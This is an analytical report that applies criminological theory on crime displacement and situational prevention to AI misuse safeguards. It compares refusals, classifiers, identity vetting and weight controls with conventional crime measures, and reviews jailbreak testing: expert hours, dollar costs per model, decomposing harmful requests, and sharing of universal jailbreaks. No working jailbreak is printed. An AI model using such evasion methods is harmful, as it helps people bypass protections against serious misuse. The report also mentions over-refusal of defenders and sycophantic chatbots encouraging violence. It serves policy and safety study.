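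Changes of method were more common than changes of place. Some prostitutes arranged meetings with clients to stay off the street, and several worked very late at night or very early in the morning. Observers on the pavement could not see these meetings, so part of the 70% fall may reflect prostitution that moved out of sight. Weisburd and colleagues urge caution for this reason, though they think the new methods were often complicated enough to reduce total offending.

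The study had no comparison sites. The team also dropped a third site, chosen for burglary, because the police had applied the measures there inconsistently, so the results cover only two trades in which sellers depend on familiar places and established customers. Such ties do little to stop a person from opening another website.

### When one crime can replace another

In 1987 Cornish and Clarke proposed a way to predict which alternatives an offender will accept. Each kind of crime has its own combination of opportunities, drawbacks and benefits, which they called its choice-structuring properties. These include the skill and planning it takes, its likely yield, the risk of arrest and whether the offender has to confront a victim. Someone whose usual crime becomes harder will compare alternatives on the properties that matter to him. He will probably switch if one is a close match, and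 otherwise he may offend less or stop.

The theory helps explain why crimes that look similar in law may be poor substitutes for each other. When banks in New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell, and researchers found no sign that offenders had moved to bank robbery or other robbery. Robbing a bank also yields cash, but it takes more nerve and planning than robbing a lone customer at a machine. In Sweden, new identity checks greatly reduced cheque fraud, with no visible rise in crimes that fraudsters might have chosen instead. But old and new cars offer a joyrider nearly the same thing, which fits the London steering-lock figures, and two equally capable AI models may be even closer substitutes than the cars.

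According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, displacement depends on an offender's motivation, familiarity with other places and methods, and available opportunities. Most offenders learn their skills from friends and experience, so they are less likely to switch to a crime that requires different skills. Occasional offenders tend to give up. When street closures and intensive policing disrupted a prostitution market in one part of London, many of the women left the trade, which they had entered mainly because it was an easy way to make money. Career criminals are more likely to look for new targets or learn a new technique, but that takes time, and they probably commit fewer crimes in the meantime.

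The centre expects people who steal to buy drugs to switch crimes more readily than other offenders, because they still need the money. But *Don't be discouraged by the displacement doomsters*, another of its guides, cites research in which addicts adjusted to a shortage by taking smaller amounts or drugs they liked less. So even a motive as strong as addiction apparently does not guarantee full displacement.

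Researchers have mostly used these ideas to explain results they already had. Hardly anyone has predicted displacement from the properties of two crimes and then tested the prediction. With so many properties to choose from, researchers can easily find one that fits whatever happened. A better test for AI would record how a safeguarded service and its likely substitutes compare on price, ability, required skill and anonymity before the safeguard changes, and then track where users go.

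### Displacement to a lesser harm

Displacement can reduce harm even when every offender switches, so the other part of the objection Barnes describes, that displacement is always bad, is wrong. In 1990, Barr and Pease called displacement benign if it leaves a better overall outcome than before, and malign if it leaves a worse one. Suppose a measure stops 100 burglaries and the burglars pick 100 pockets instead. The number of crimes is the same, but the harm has fallen if a burglary is worse for its victim than a stolen wallet.

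If a measure prevents *n* crimes that each do harm *H*, and offenders commit *m* substitute crimes that each do harm *h*, the net gain is

*nH* − *mh*.

With full displacement, *m* equals *n*, and the measure is still worthwhile whenever *h* is less than *H*. The two harms are difficult to estimate. Economists have put money values on different crimes, counting distress as well as lost property, and these estimates at least allow a rough comparison. But people may reasonably disagree about how many picked pockets do as much harm as one burglary.

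By the same formula, a measure that prevents its target crime can still increase total harm. If a professional car thief gets round an immobiliser by breaking into the owner's house for the keys, or by threatening her, the substitute crime does more harm than the theft it replaces. A few such switches could cancel the benefit of many prevented thefts, so counting only stolen cars could hide a net increase in harm.

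The difference between *H* and *h* can be enormous in violent crime. Someone who fails to make a weapon that would have killed thousands, and attacks people with a knife instead, has switched completely, yet nearly all his intended victims survive. A safeguard against mass-casualty weapons can therefore be valuable even if attackers still want to kill. Estimating how often terrorists settle for less deadly methods requires evidence beyond the formula. Some blocked attackers might choose a substitute that is just as deadly, or spend the delay preparing more carefully.

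### Crimes too rare to count

The evidence on displacement is weaker than one would expect from the number of studies. Guerette (2009), in *Pull, Push, and Expansion of Situational Crime Prevention Evaluation*, appraised 206 evaluations from 1970 to 2007. The most common design compared crime before and after a measure, without a comparison group. Only 7% of the evaluations had both a buffer and a comparison area, and only 3% were randomised experiments. All the randomised experiments concluded that the measure had worked, but this does not show where the blocked offenders went.

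None of the evaluations examined perpetrator displacement. That omission matters more for organised groups, which can replace a member who gives up, than for impulsive theft, where nobody is waiting to take over. Researchers also miss offenders who move to another police district or take up crimes that victims rarely report. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives internet fraud as an example of an offence that is hard to detect, and accepts that published displacement rates may be too low.

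Evaluations with short follow-up periods can also miss displacement. In the scheme that closed off the backs of houses, burglars turned to the front only after some time. Burglary still fell substantially overall, so displacement can occur alongside a large net benefit.

These methods don't work for very rare crimes. Suppose a protected area, its buffer, and a matched control area for each all have about five crimes a year. Comparing the four areas before and after a measure involves eight counts. If the crimes occur independently, the variance of each count is about equal to its average, so the combined variance is 8 × 5 = 40 and the standard deviation is about 6.3. By the usual standard, researchers would need a net change of more than 12 crimes to rule out chance. Even a measure that ended all crime in the protected area would prevent only about five, too few to meet that standard.

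Attempts at mass murder with a biological or chemical weapon are far rarer than that, and no one can measure their displacement by counting the offences that moved into a surrounding buffer zone. That leaves only the general prediction in the centre's guide that highly motivated offenders are more likely to find another opportunity than to stop.

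## Which of the twenty-five prevention techniques have counterparts in AI safeguards?

A determined offender is likely to look for a way around a single obstacle, so defenders usually combine obstacles of different kinds. Criminologists' standard list of these kinds is the grid of twenty-five techniques that Cornish and Clarke published in 2003. Clarke's 1997 version had sixteen techniques under four strategies, and a later dispute about whether situations can create the wish to offend led to a fifth strategy.

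The conventional examples in the table below come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, a one-page version of the grid. The last two columns are this report's interpretation, not a published classification. A match is close if the safeguard affects an offender in much the same way as the conventional measure, loose if it has a similar aim but works differently, and absent if ordinary AI services have nothing comparable.

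| Strategy | Technique | Conventional example | Nearest AI safeguard | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Target harden | Steering locks and immobilisers | Refusal training and classifiers | Close |
| Increase the effort | Control access to facilities | Entry phones, baggage screening | Vetted access to sensitive capabilities | Close |
| Increase the effort | Screen exits | Electronic tags on merchandise | Classifiers that check answers | Close |
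| Increase the effort | Deflect offenders | Street closures | Blocking sign-ups from some countries | Loose |
| Increase the effort | Control tools and weapons | Limits on selling spray paint to juveniles | Withholding a model's weights (its parameters) | Close |
| Increase the risks | Extend guardianship | Going out in a group at night | None | Absent |
| Increase the risks | Assist natural surveillance | Better street lighting | None | Absent |
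| Increase the risks | Reduce anonymity | Taxi driver IDs | Identity checks | Close |
| Increase the risks | Use place managers | Two clerks in a convenience store | Staff who review flagged conversations | Loose |
| Increase the risks | Strengthen formal surveillance | Burglar alarms, security guards | Automated monitoring and account bans | Close |
| Reduce the rewards | Conceal targets | Unmarked bullion trucks | None | Absent |
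| Reduce the rewards | Remove targets | Removable car radios | Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Close |
| Reduce the rewards | Identify property | Cattle branding | Watermarks in AI-made images | Loose |
| Reduce the rewards | Disrupt markets | Monitoring pawn shops | Buying up jailbreaks offered for sale | Loose |
| Reduce the rewards | Deny benefits | Ink tags on clothes | Less specific answers | Close |
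| Reduce provocations | Reduce frustrations and stress | Efficient queues and polite service | Polite refusals that give a reason | Close |
| Reduce provocations | Avoid disputes | Separate enclosures for rival soccer fans | Declining without arguing | Loose |
| Reduce provocations | Reduce emotional arousal | Controls on violent pornography | Limits on graphic violence in answers | Close |
| Reduce provocations | Neutralize peer pressure | "It's OK to say No" | Training chatbots not to endorse violent ideas | Loose |
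| Reduce provocations | Discourage imitation | Rapid repair of vandalism | Rapid repair of known jailbreaks | Close |
| Remove excuses | Set rules | Rental agreements | Usage policies | Close |
| Remove excuses | Post instructions | "No Parking" signs | Warnings before a ban | Close |
| Remove excuses | Alert conscience | "Shoplifting is stealing" | Refusals that name the harm | Close |
| Remove excuses | Assist compliance | Litter bins | Offering a safe alternative | Loose |
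| Remove excuses | Control drugs and alcohol | Breathalyzers in pubs | None | Absent |

On this reading, fourteen techniques have a close counterpart, seven have a loose one and four have none. Other people would sort some techniques differently, partly because one measure can serve several strategies, as Clarke acknowledged in 2004. For example, a classifier works like a lock when it screens requests, like a shop's exit tag when it screens answers, and like a burglar alarm when it also records what it blocks.

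### Locks and classifiers

Engine immobilisers and AI classifiers both come with the product and work without anyone watching. The immobiliser's task is simpler because it only has to detect a key, which the owner has and a thief usually doesn't, so it can work without assessing the driver's intentions. A classifier has to infer from a request's wording whether an answer would be dangerous, and a nurse and a poisoner may ask about the same overdose in the same words.

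Mistakes in both directions are therefore likely. *Refining the Blunt Instruments of Cybersecurity* (Parkin and Chua, 2020) calls a control blunt if it reduces malicious behaviour at the expense of legitimate behaviour, such as an automated system that blocks attackers and ordinary users alike. Parkin and Chua want organisations to count legitimate activity among the assets they protect, alongside data and equipment, and to consult the people affected before choosing a control.

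Dangerous requests also get through. One way past a classifier is to split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute tested this in simulated criminal projects and found that models gave more help than they did in response to openly malicious requests or basic jailbreaks (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*).

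### Checking the person as well as the request

In cybersecurity, the first steps are the same whether someone wants to repair a flaw in a program or exploit it, so a safeguard that blocks those steps also blocks defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have run into high refusal rates across the leading models.

OpenAI has tried to solve this problem by vetting users. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and in April the company added further levels for people willing to prove that they work in defence, as PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes the change as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who can use the most sensitive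 capabilities. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Access, which has two levels of approval, Blue and Red.

Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on most of OpenAI's general models when a verified user does defensive work, such as analysing malicious software or checking that a fix works. OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on its flagship model, Astra, at this level. Daybreak Red, which requires separate approval and stronger verification, also reduces refusals on Astra and gives access to models specialised for cybersecurity. Red users may do authorised penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission.

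Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they plan. Approval is not automatic, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* page. A user who has Daybreak still has to switch on the reduced refusals, for example with a toggle beside the choice of model in the company's coding app.

Daybreak resembles a door with an electronic card reader, because both admit people according to who they are. In both cases, an approved person can misuse their access or have it stolen. Vetting may also favour large institutions, which can prove who they are more easily than a volunteer who maintains free software. The users that OpenAI names in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* include NATO and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland. But OpenAI also announced in September 2026, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, that it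 had committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for the defenders of essential services.

Vetted users appear to benefit. By OpenAI's account, the European Union's cybersecurity agency used its models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions rely on, and developers have since fixed all four. Such results don't measure how many impostors the checks keep out. Someone would have to submit false applications and count the approvals to find out.

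Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes the same approach for other dangers, restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted groups and uses. Harmful and legitimate work overlap in biology as they do in cybersecurity, because a vaccine researcher may need information that would also help someone spread a disease.

### Anonymity and the tools of the crime

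Identity checks link an account to a named person, much as a licence on the dashboard identifies a taxi driver. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) include such checks among a hypothetical developer's safeguards. They expect that a banned novice will find it hard to open another account and will probably attract suspicion if he tries. The checks therefore increase the effort that misuse takes as well as the risk of detection.

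A company can check the identity of every user or only of those who want sensitive help. Checking everyone makes bans harder to evade, but it takes anonymity from many harmless users, some of whom have good reasons to want it, such as a person asking about an abusive husband. Programmes like Daybreak limit the loss of privacy to people who gain something in return, but anonymous users can still try to get past the ordinary safeguards.

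Withholding a model's weights resembles a ban on selling spray paint to juveniles, because both keep a useful tool from people who might misuse it. Mai and colleagues provide some evidence that withholding weights matters, since the two models that gave the most usable criminal help in their tests were open-weight models that someone had retrained to remove the safeguards. Overall, they judged that text-generating models gave fairly little help with fraud and cybercrime beyond what the web already offers, unless the user worked hard to get round the safeguards.

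When a shop stops selling spray paint, the supply falls because people use up what they have, but a model's weights never run out, and anyone who has downloaded them can make perfect copies. Controls on weights therefore have to come before release, and even then they work only until another developer publishes an equally capable model.

### Making success less useful

A thief can leave a shop with an ink-tagged coat, but forcing the tag off ruins it. The nearest AI equivalent is an answer that leaves out the details that matter. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to different kinds of refusal, calls this partial compliance. The model gives general information related to the request but no specific guidance, and it doesn't say that it has refused.

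A person who doesn't realise that an answer is incomplete has no reason to rephrase the question or try a jailbreak. But a student with an honest question may not realise it either, and may leave with a worse answer than a library would have given her. The ink tag works largely because thieves can see it and know what it does, whereas a vague answer that passes for a full one deters nobody and at best wastes an offender's time.

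Clymer and colleagues also propose two measures against the spread of jailbreaks. Their hypothetical developer pays for reports of jailbreaks and buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might conceivably spend. It also updates its models every 24 hours to resist newly discovered methods. The daily updates resemble the quick cleaning of graffiti, since both leave less for other people to copy. The purchases are a weaker match for the monitoring of pawn shops, which makes stolen goods harder to sell, because buying jailbreaks adds to demand and may encourage people to make more.

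### Can a situation create the wish to offend?

Clarke's earlier classifications mostly assumed that the offender already wanted to commit the crime. Wortley objected that the setting sometimes creates that desire. He called the features of a setting that do this precipitators and described four kinds. Prompts bring an offence to mind, as an open window may for a burglar. Pressures come from other people, such as friends who steal or a boss who wants false accounts. Permissions weaken a moral rule, as when an employee believes that everyone else takes bribes. Provocations, such as crowding, noise or equipment that fails, cause stress that can turn into aggression.

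In Wortley's model, precipitators first make a person ready to offend. Opportunity comes second, because even someone who has lost his temper usually considers the likely consequences before he acts. Removing the precipitator could therefore keep him from considering the crime at all. Wortley also warned that obtrusive obstacles, such as heavy locks and dictatorial notices, can provoke people or become a challenge that makes a committed offender try harder.

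Cornish and Clarke agreed that this happens but thought it explained fewer crimes than Wortley suggested. They distinguished three idealised types of offender. The predator arrives ready to offend and has few scruples. The mundane offender is mostly law-abiding and needs an excuse to drive home drunk or fiddle his expenses. The provoked offender acts only because something in the situation provokes him. They doubted that many people fit this last type completely, because provocation usually works on people whose existing concerns have primed them to react.

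Cornish and Clarke therefore gave precipitators a smaller role than Wortley had proposed. He wanted a separate table of sixteen techniques to accompany Clarke's sixteen. They put most of his measures against permissions under "remove excuses" and combined many of the others into a new column, "reduce provocations".

### The agreeable chatbot

A chatbot that agrees too readily is a precipitator in Wortley's sense, mainly because it gives permission. If a man writes that his former colleagues deserve to die and the chatbot sympathises without reservation, its answer may help him set aside his remaining scruples. It may also take the place of friends who encourage him, so the table matches training against such answers with the technique for neutralising peer pressure.

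In their reply to Wortley, Cornish and Clarke thought that a single exposure to a precipitator rarely does much unless it threatens someone's life or is the final provocation for someone already close to acting. Repeated exposure has more effect, above all in places that people cannot leave, such as prisons. A user can close a chat at any time, but someone who returns to it every night for months still gets the repeated exposure. By their reasoning, a long attachment is therefore much more worrying than one sympathetic answer.

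The evidence that chatbots have encouraged violence comes mainly from individual cases. Plaintiffs in American lawsuits allege that chatbots intensified paranoid delusions in people who went on to kill. Even if the conversations took place as alleged, the killings might have happened anyway, because such delusions can lead to violence without a chatbot. To estimate the effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not have such conversations, and killings are too rare for a small study to detect a difference. Experiments could measure something milder, such as whether an agreeable answer leaves an angry person angrier than a neutral answer does.

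### The curt refusal

A curt refusal may provoke people as a broken ticket machine does. Researchers have studied this more than they have studied agreeable chatbots, but they measured annoyance and satisfaction, not aggression. *Let Them Down Easy!* compared direct refusals, refusals with explanations, answers that redirect the user, partial compliance and full compliance. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that users in that study viewed unexplained direct refusals more negatively than responses that gave safe general information and held back the harmful details. An earlier study by Wester and colleagues also found short denials more frustrating than informative ones.

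Explaining refusals seems to help only when they are occasional. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate a system's responses over eighteen exchanges. The system never refused some participants, and refused others either occasionally or often. Half of the refusing versions said only that the system was unable to answer, and the other half added a reason. The reason made people more satisfied with occasional refusals but not with frequent ones. Participants also preferred false answers to refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones.

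In that experiment, the system's stated reason for refusing was missing or conflicting information, whereas a safety refusal may feel more like an accusation. If frequency matters in the same way, safety refusals will most annoy people whose work often involves dangerous subjects, such as toxicologists and security researchers. Vetted access would help them more than better wording, which would do little.

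For violence, Cornish and Clarke's conditions suggest that a refusal is a weak provocation, because it is brief, it threatens nobody, and the user can leave. It could still push someone in a rage or a crisis to violence, so there is reason to word refusals gently on violent subjects even if the average effect is close to zero. However, giving a reason for a refusal may show a persistent user which part of his request to disguise.

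### Rules and conscience

Like the rules in a rental agreement, a usage policy lists what the company forbids, so that users cannot claim they didn't know. Few people read such documents, but a refusal or warning brings the rule to their attention when it applies. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that temporarily suspends users after repeated suspicious requests, then warns them, and bans them only if they continue.

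A refusal can also state the harm, as a shop does with a sign that shoplifting is stealing. This suits the people Cornish and Clarke call mundane offenders. A teenager who asks for a humiliating fake picture of a classmate may think of it as a joke, and a sentence about what it would do to her could be enough to change that. Cornish and Clarke expected such appeals to have little or no effect on predators, who have already settled any moral doubts. The appeals are even less likely to work on many people who want to cause mass casualties, because they may believe that their cause justifies the killing.

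Moral messages can also misfire with ordinary people. Cornish and Clarke noted that a sign about shoplifting may give someone the idea, and that petty or unenforceable rules can provoke defiance. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) found that when a chatbot challenged people's choices, guilt made some of them uncomfortable without making them reflect, while others called the chatbot rude or complained that it wasn't doing what they had asked. Nahar and colleagues cite research by Pasch in which users rated refusals on ethical grounds substantially lower than standard responses.

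A refusal that briefly and neutrally states the rule and the reason for it probably carries less risk than a lecture, but it may also do less to alert the user's conscience. The best wording may differ between a request about poisons and one about a classmate's photograph. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) notes that there is little research on refusals that reflect the subject of the request.

### Where the grid falls short

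The grid sorts measures without ranking them or showing that they work. A company could fill twenty cells with weak safeguards and have an AI system that is easier to misuse than a rival's with three good ones. Cornish and Clarke warned that more techniques mean more prevention only if the new ones differ from the old and are just as effective. They acknowledged that the order of the columns gives some hint of their priorities, with effort, risk and reward ahead of provocations and excuses. That order is based on their judgement about which offenders matter most, not on a comparison of results.

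When a measure works, it can be hard to tell which technique caused the effect. Cornish and Clarke give the example of a slow library checkout, which tempts people to skip the queue and also suggests that the staff are too busy to notice. A refusal also has several effects. It requires more effort from the user, hints that somebody may be watching and expresses disapproval. If harmful requests fell after a company rewrote its refusals, the company could not tell from the fall alone which of these had caused it.

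The grid also assumes that other people are present, such as a second clerk or passers-by who can see by street lighting. Some online services have rough equivalents. Maras, who has applied situational prevention to cybercrime, counts the moderators of online platforms as place managers, and Facebook hired more of them after Steven Stephens posted a video of himself killing a man. But other users could watch that video and report it.

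Guardianship and natural surveillance have no counterpart in the table because nobody else is present in a private chat. Automated monitoring has to replace the neighbours and passers-by, and a company's staff usually see only what it flags. There is no such monitoring when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

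## How much effort do AI safeguards add, and whom would that stop?

Testers measure the strength of a company's safeguards by trying to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. They have published the effort this took in hours of expert work and in dollars.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested more than thirty leading AI systems in its first two years. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to get the first to answer requests that would help someone misuse biology, and more than 7 hours to get the second to do so, roughly 40 times as long.

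Part of this difference arose because the testers used an already public jailbreak on the first system but had to invent one for the second. The 10 minutes were therefore spent applying a known method, while most of the 7 hours went into finding a new one. If somebody published the second jailbreak, the next attacker might also need only minutes.

The figures come from only two systems and from one of the most heavily defended domains, although the government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the change as one "between model generations", which suggests a trend across the industry. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who heads the institute's testing team, says that on one model his team needed about 5 hours for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The time also ranged from about 30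 minutes to about 5 hours between companies' latest models.

More capable models are not much harder to jailbreak. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard science test accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. Davies attributes the improvement in resistance mainly to companies' work on safeguards, so companies largely choose how much friction to add.

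The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. In spring 2026, it spent six hours developing one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) described the next model's safeguards as the company's most robust yet. But the institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch, some within hours, according to a summary of the card by Penligent, a security company. The testers had extensive inside access that ordinary users lack, so an outsider might take longer.

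Expert hours are also a poor guide to how long a novice would need. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to take far longer to develop an attack like the 7-hour one, but gives no figure. The tests measure how often a model complies, not whether its answers are correct or a novice could use them. Davies calls time a rough measure, and it may become rougher. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated way of finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems, which could replace some of the expert's hours with computing.

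### Dollars per jailbreak

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, measured how much money it costs to bypass safeguards. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from public sources. Their software combined the techniques at random in 1,000 ways, and an experienced tester specified another 500 combinations by hand. They ran all 1,500 against four leading models in July 2026.

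A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it got a model to comply with at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in a domain. The five domains were chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Average cost of finding one at random | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
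| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists | 0 |

The two lower prices are averages, the cost of the search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and some of the 63 may be minor variations on the same idea, which makes the first one harder to find than the average suggests. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, roughly

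cost = price per attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts per combination,

with a correction for near-duplicates. This gives $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Neither range includes biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is therefore misleading when it claims that $58 was enough to extract harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. The results of the random search, like the institute's, suggest that companies have defended biology better than most other subjects.

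The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such combinations would work. An attacker searching the same way would need more than 300 tries on average, at an estimated cost of at least $14,200. The bound depends on the size of the test as well as the strength of the safeguards. If the team had tried twice as many combinations and all had failed, the bound would have been about twice as high.

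The floor also applies only to this kind of search. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods, which adjust to a model's responses and are often more powerful and expensive. That probably explains how GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 combinations in the same month that OpenAI reported the institute's successful attacks on GPT-5.6. According to the news site Forkast, the US government disabled another model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026 because of jailbreak vulnerabilities and lifted the controls on 1 July.

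The prices exclude the attacker's time, the risk of a ban and the cost of building FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a particular person would spend. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate, though they cite recent research suggesting that jailbreaks only slightly degrade newer models' answers. Their automated graders missed about 24% of the successful responses in a sample that people also graded, so the true number of jailbreaks may be higher.

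Rankings can change quickly. *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026), from the security company F5, used a different measure and also put Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last among the models F5 added in August. In F5's later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 was third. These tests therefore describe particular versions, and a company's next version may do much better or worse.

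There is no set rate for converting the institute's hours into FAR.AI's dollars. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, has released a first framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The framework covers only cybersecurity safeguards.

### Comparing effort with persistence

A 7-hour obstacle will stop someone who gives up after an hour but not someone who is prepared to spend a year. Clymer and colleagues turn this into a method for estimating risk. A company first measures how long its safeguards take to evade, and then compares that with how long people are willing to spend on causing the harm. They express the expected yearly damage as

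*R* = *aD* ∫ *p(t) f(t) dt*.

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from each success. The function *f(t)* describes how much time people put into an attempt, and *p(t)* is the chance that someone who puts in *t* hours succeeds. The company calculates *R* with and without the AI system, and the difference is the risk the system adds.

In this model, safeguards work by delaying progress. Suppose getting past them takes 40 hours in all. Someone who works for 240 hours then has the same chance of success as after 200 hours without safeguards. The delay prevents harm to the extent that people run out of time or patience before they make up the lost hours. Testers account for bans by estimating how long a banned user would need to get back in and adding that to the total.

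A simpler, invented example shows why the distribution of persistence matters. Suppose 10,000 opportunists and 5 mass-casualty aspirants want harmful help from an AI system. The opportunists will try to get past its safeguards for 2 hours on average, and the aspirants for 500 hours. If persistence follows an exponential distribution with mean *m*, the share of people still trying after *h* hours is

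*S(h)* = e^(−*h/m*).

An expected 3.0% of the opportunists (e^(−3.5)) and 98.6% of the aspirants (e^(−0.014)) get past a 7-hour obstacle. The table gives the expected numbers for obstacles of different lengths.

| Time needed to get past the safeguard | Opportunists remaining, of 10,000 | Aspirants remaining, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 9,200 | 5.0 |
| 7 hours | 302 | 4.9 |
| 70 hours | 0 | 4.3 |
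| 700 hours | 0 | 1.2 |

The 7-hour safeguard stops 97% of the people who would misuse the system but hardly any of the most dangerous ones. Its value depends on how much harm each group would do. The safeguard prevents about 65% of the total expected harm if an aspirant would do 1,000 times as much as an opportunist, but about 3% if an aspirant would do 100,000 times as much. A company that reported only the fall in misuse attempts would report a 97% reduction in both cases.

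### What the example takes for granted

The result depends most on the two mean persistence times, which are made up. If the opportunists' mean were 20 hours instead of 2, about 7,000 of them would get past the 7-hour obstacle. Clymer and colleagues would have experts estimate how long people persist, and they call their own version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

Under the exponential distribution, someone who has already tried for six hours is exactly as likely to give up in the next hour as someone who has just started. But the people still trying after six hours are probably the more stubborn ones. A distribution that allows for this has the same 2-hour mean but a longer tail, with a share of (1 + *h*/2)^(−2) still trying after *h* hours. It leaves 494 opportunists after 7 hours, compared with 302 under the exponential distribution. After 40 hours it leaves 23, while the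 exponential distribution leaves none. The choice of distribution therefore matters little when estimating the effect of a short obstacle, but it greatly affects claims that a long one would stop everybody.

The example also assumes that anyone who spends 7 hours will succeed. Someone without the necessary skill might try for 500 hours and fail, so the safeguard could stop some people however much time they were willing to spend. But anyone who can get equally good help from a less protected model would need less time than the table assumes.

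### Ten hours in a project of months

Critics of safeguards object that even ten hours spent on a jailbreak is trivial to someone building a weapon. A six-month project at 40 hours a week takes about 1,040 hours, so the jailbreak adds about 1%.

Some specialists have shared this pessimism. Davies thinks the field is far from solving the problem against dedicated adversaries, because attackers have become more sophisticated each time defenders made progress. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, was until recently fairly pessimistic about stopping fringe people from using AI to do as much harm as possible, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to a podcast interview.

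The objection is right about willingness, but safeguards might still stop such people if an obstacle that takes an expert ten hours takes a novice hundreds. In the example, an obstacle that takes a novice 700 hours would stop almost four of the five aspirants. Nobody has published a measurement that supports multiplying expert hours by 100, or even by 10, to estimate novice hours. Testers could measure this by paying novices to attempt the same task as the experts, though they would have to keep any successful methods secret.

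The search may also expose the attacker. Under FAR.AI's procedure, an attacker tests each combination on eight harmful requests before deciding whether to continue. At Grok 4.5's success rate of 63 in 1,000, the attacker would try about 16 combinations, or some 130 harmful requests, before finding one that worked. At the highest rate consistent with the results for the strongest models, the search would take almost 2,700 requests. A company that monitors its service would have many chances to notice these requests, especially if identity checks let it link them to one person.

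Friction makes that monitoring easier by reducing the number of people to watch. In the example, one in 2,000 people who begin is an aspirant, compared with about one in 62 of those still trying after 7 hours. The company's staff could look much more closely at each remaining case. But an aspirant who used someone else's jailbreak would make far fewer suspicious requests and might go unnoticed.

A company can increase the effort further by fixing jailbreaks. Suppose an attacker needs AI help throughout a six-month project, and the company finds and fixes each jailbreak after two weeks. He would need thirteen jailbreaks, which would take 130 hours at ten hours each. In the example, that would leave 3.9 of the 5 aspirants. The fixes would have little effect on someone who could get everything he needed in a weekend and save the answers.

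The standard tests may also overestimate how much safeguards hinder someone who has very few questions. They measure how long it takes to find a method that works on most requests in a domain, because testers assume that a serious attacker will need help repeatedly. Someone who lacks one piece of information needs only one answer, which could be easier to get. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for threats where a few answers are enough to cause great harm.

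### One jailbreak, many users

A burglar has to force each door himself, but a person who uses somebody else's jailbreak only has to find it and apply it. If that takes 10 minutes, the 7-hour safeguard in the example stops only 800 of the 10,000 opportunists, instead of about 9,700.

*Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's evaluation of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, describes the risk that the same piece of text can defeat the model's safeguards on many different requests, so people with little skill can use it too.

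The number of people searching for jailbreaks also affects how long a safeguard lasts, because people share what they find. Suppose finding a jailbreak takes 1,000 hours on average, more than most aspirants in the example would spend. If 500 hobbyists each search for two hours a week, together they will find about one a week. Many of them will not want to hurt anyone, but an aspirant can use any jailbreak they post.

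A company that runs its model as an online service can repair it for all users at once, whereas a carmaker would have to recall every car to replace a defective immobiliser. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers who find one have no safe and reliable way to report it. Companies may therefore hear of some jailbreaks later than they could.

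The faster a company repairs jailbreaks, the more of the time its safeguard is useful. If a new jailbreak becomes public an average of *g* days after the last repair, and the company takes *d* days to fix it, people can copy a working jailbreak for a share *d*/(*g* + *d*) of the time. When *g* is seven, that share is 12.5% with a one-day repair and 81% with a 30-day repair.

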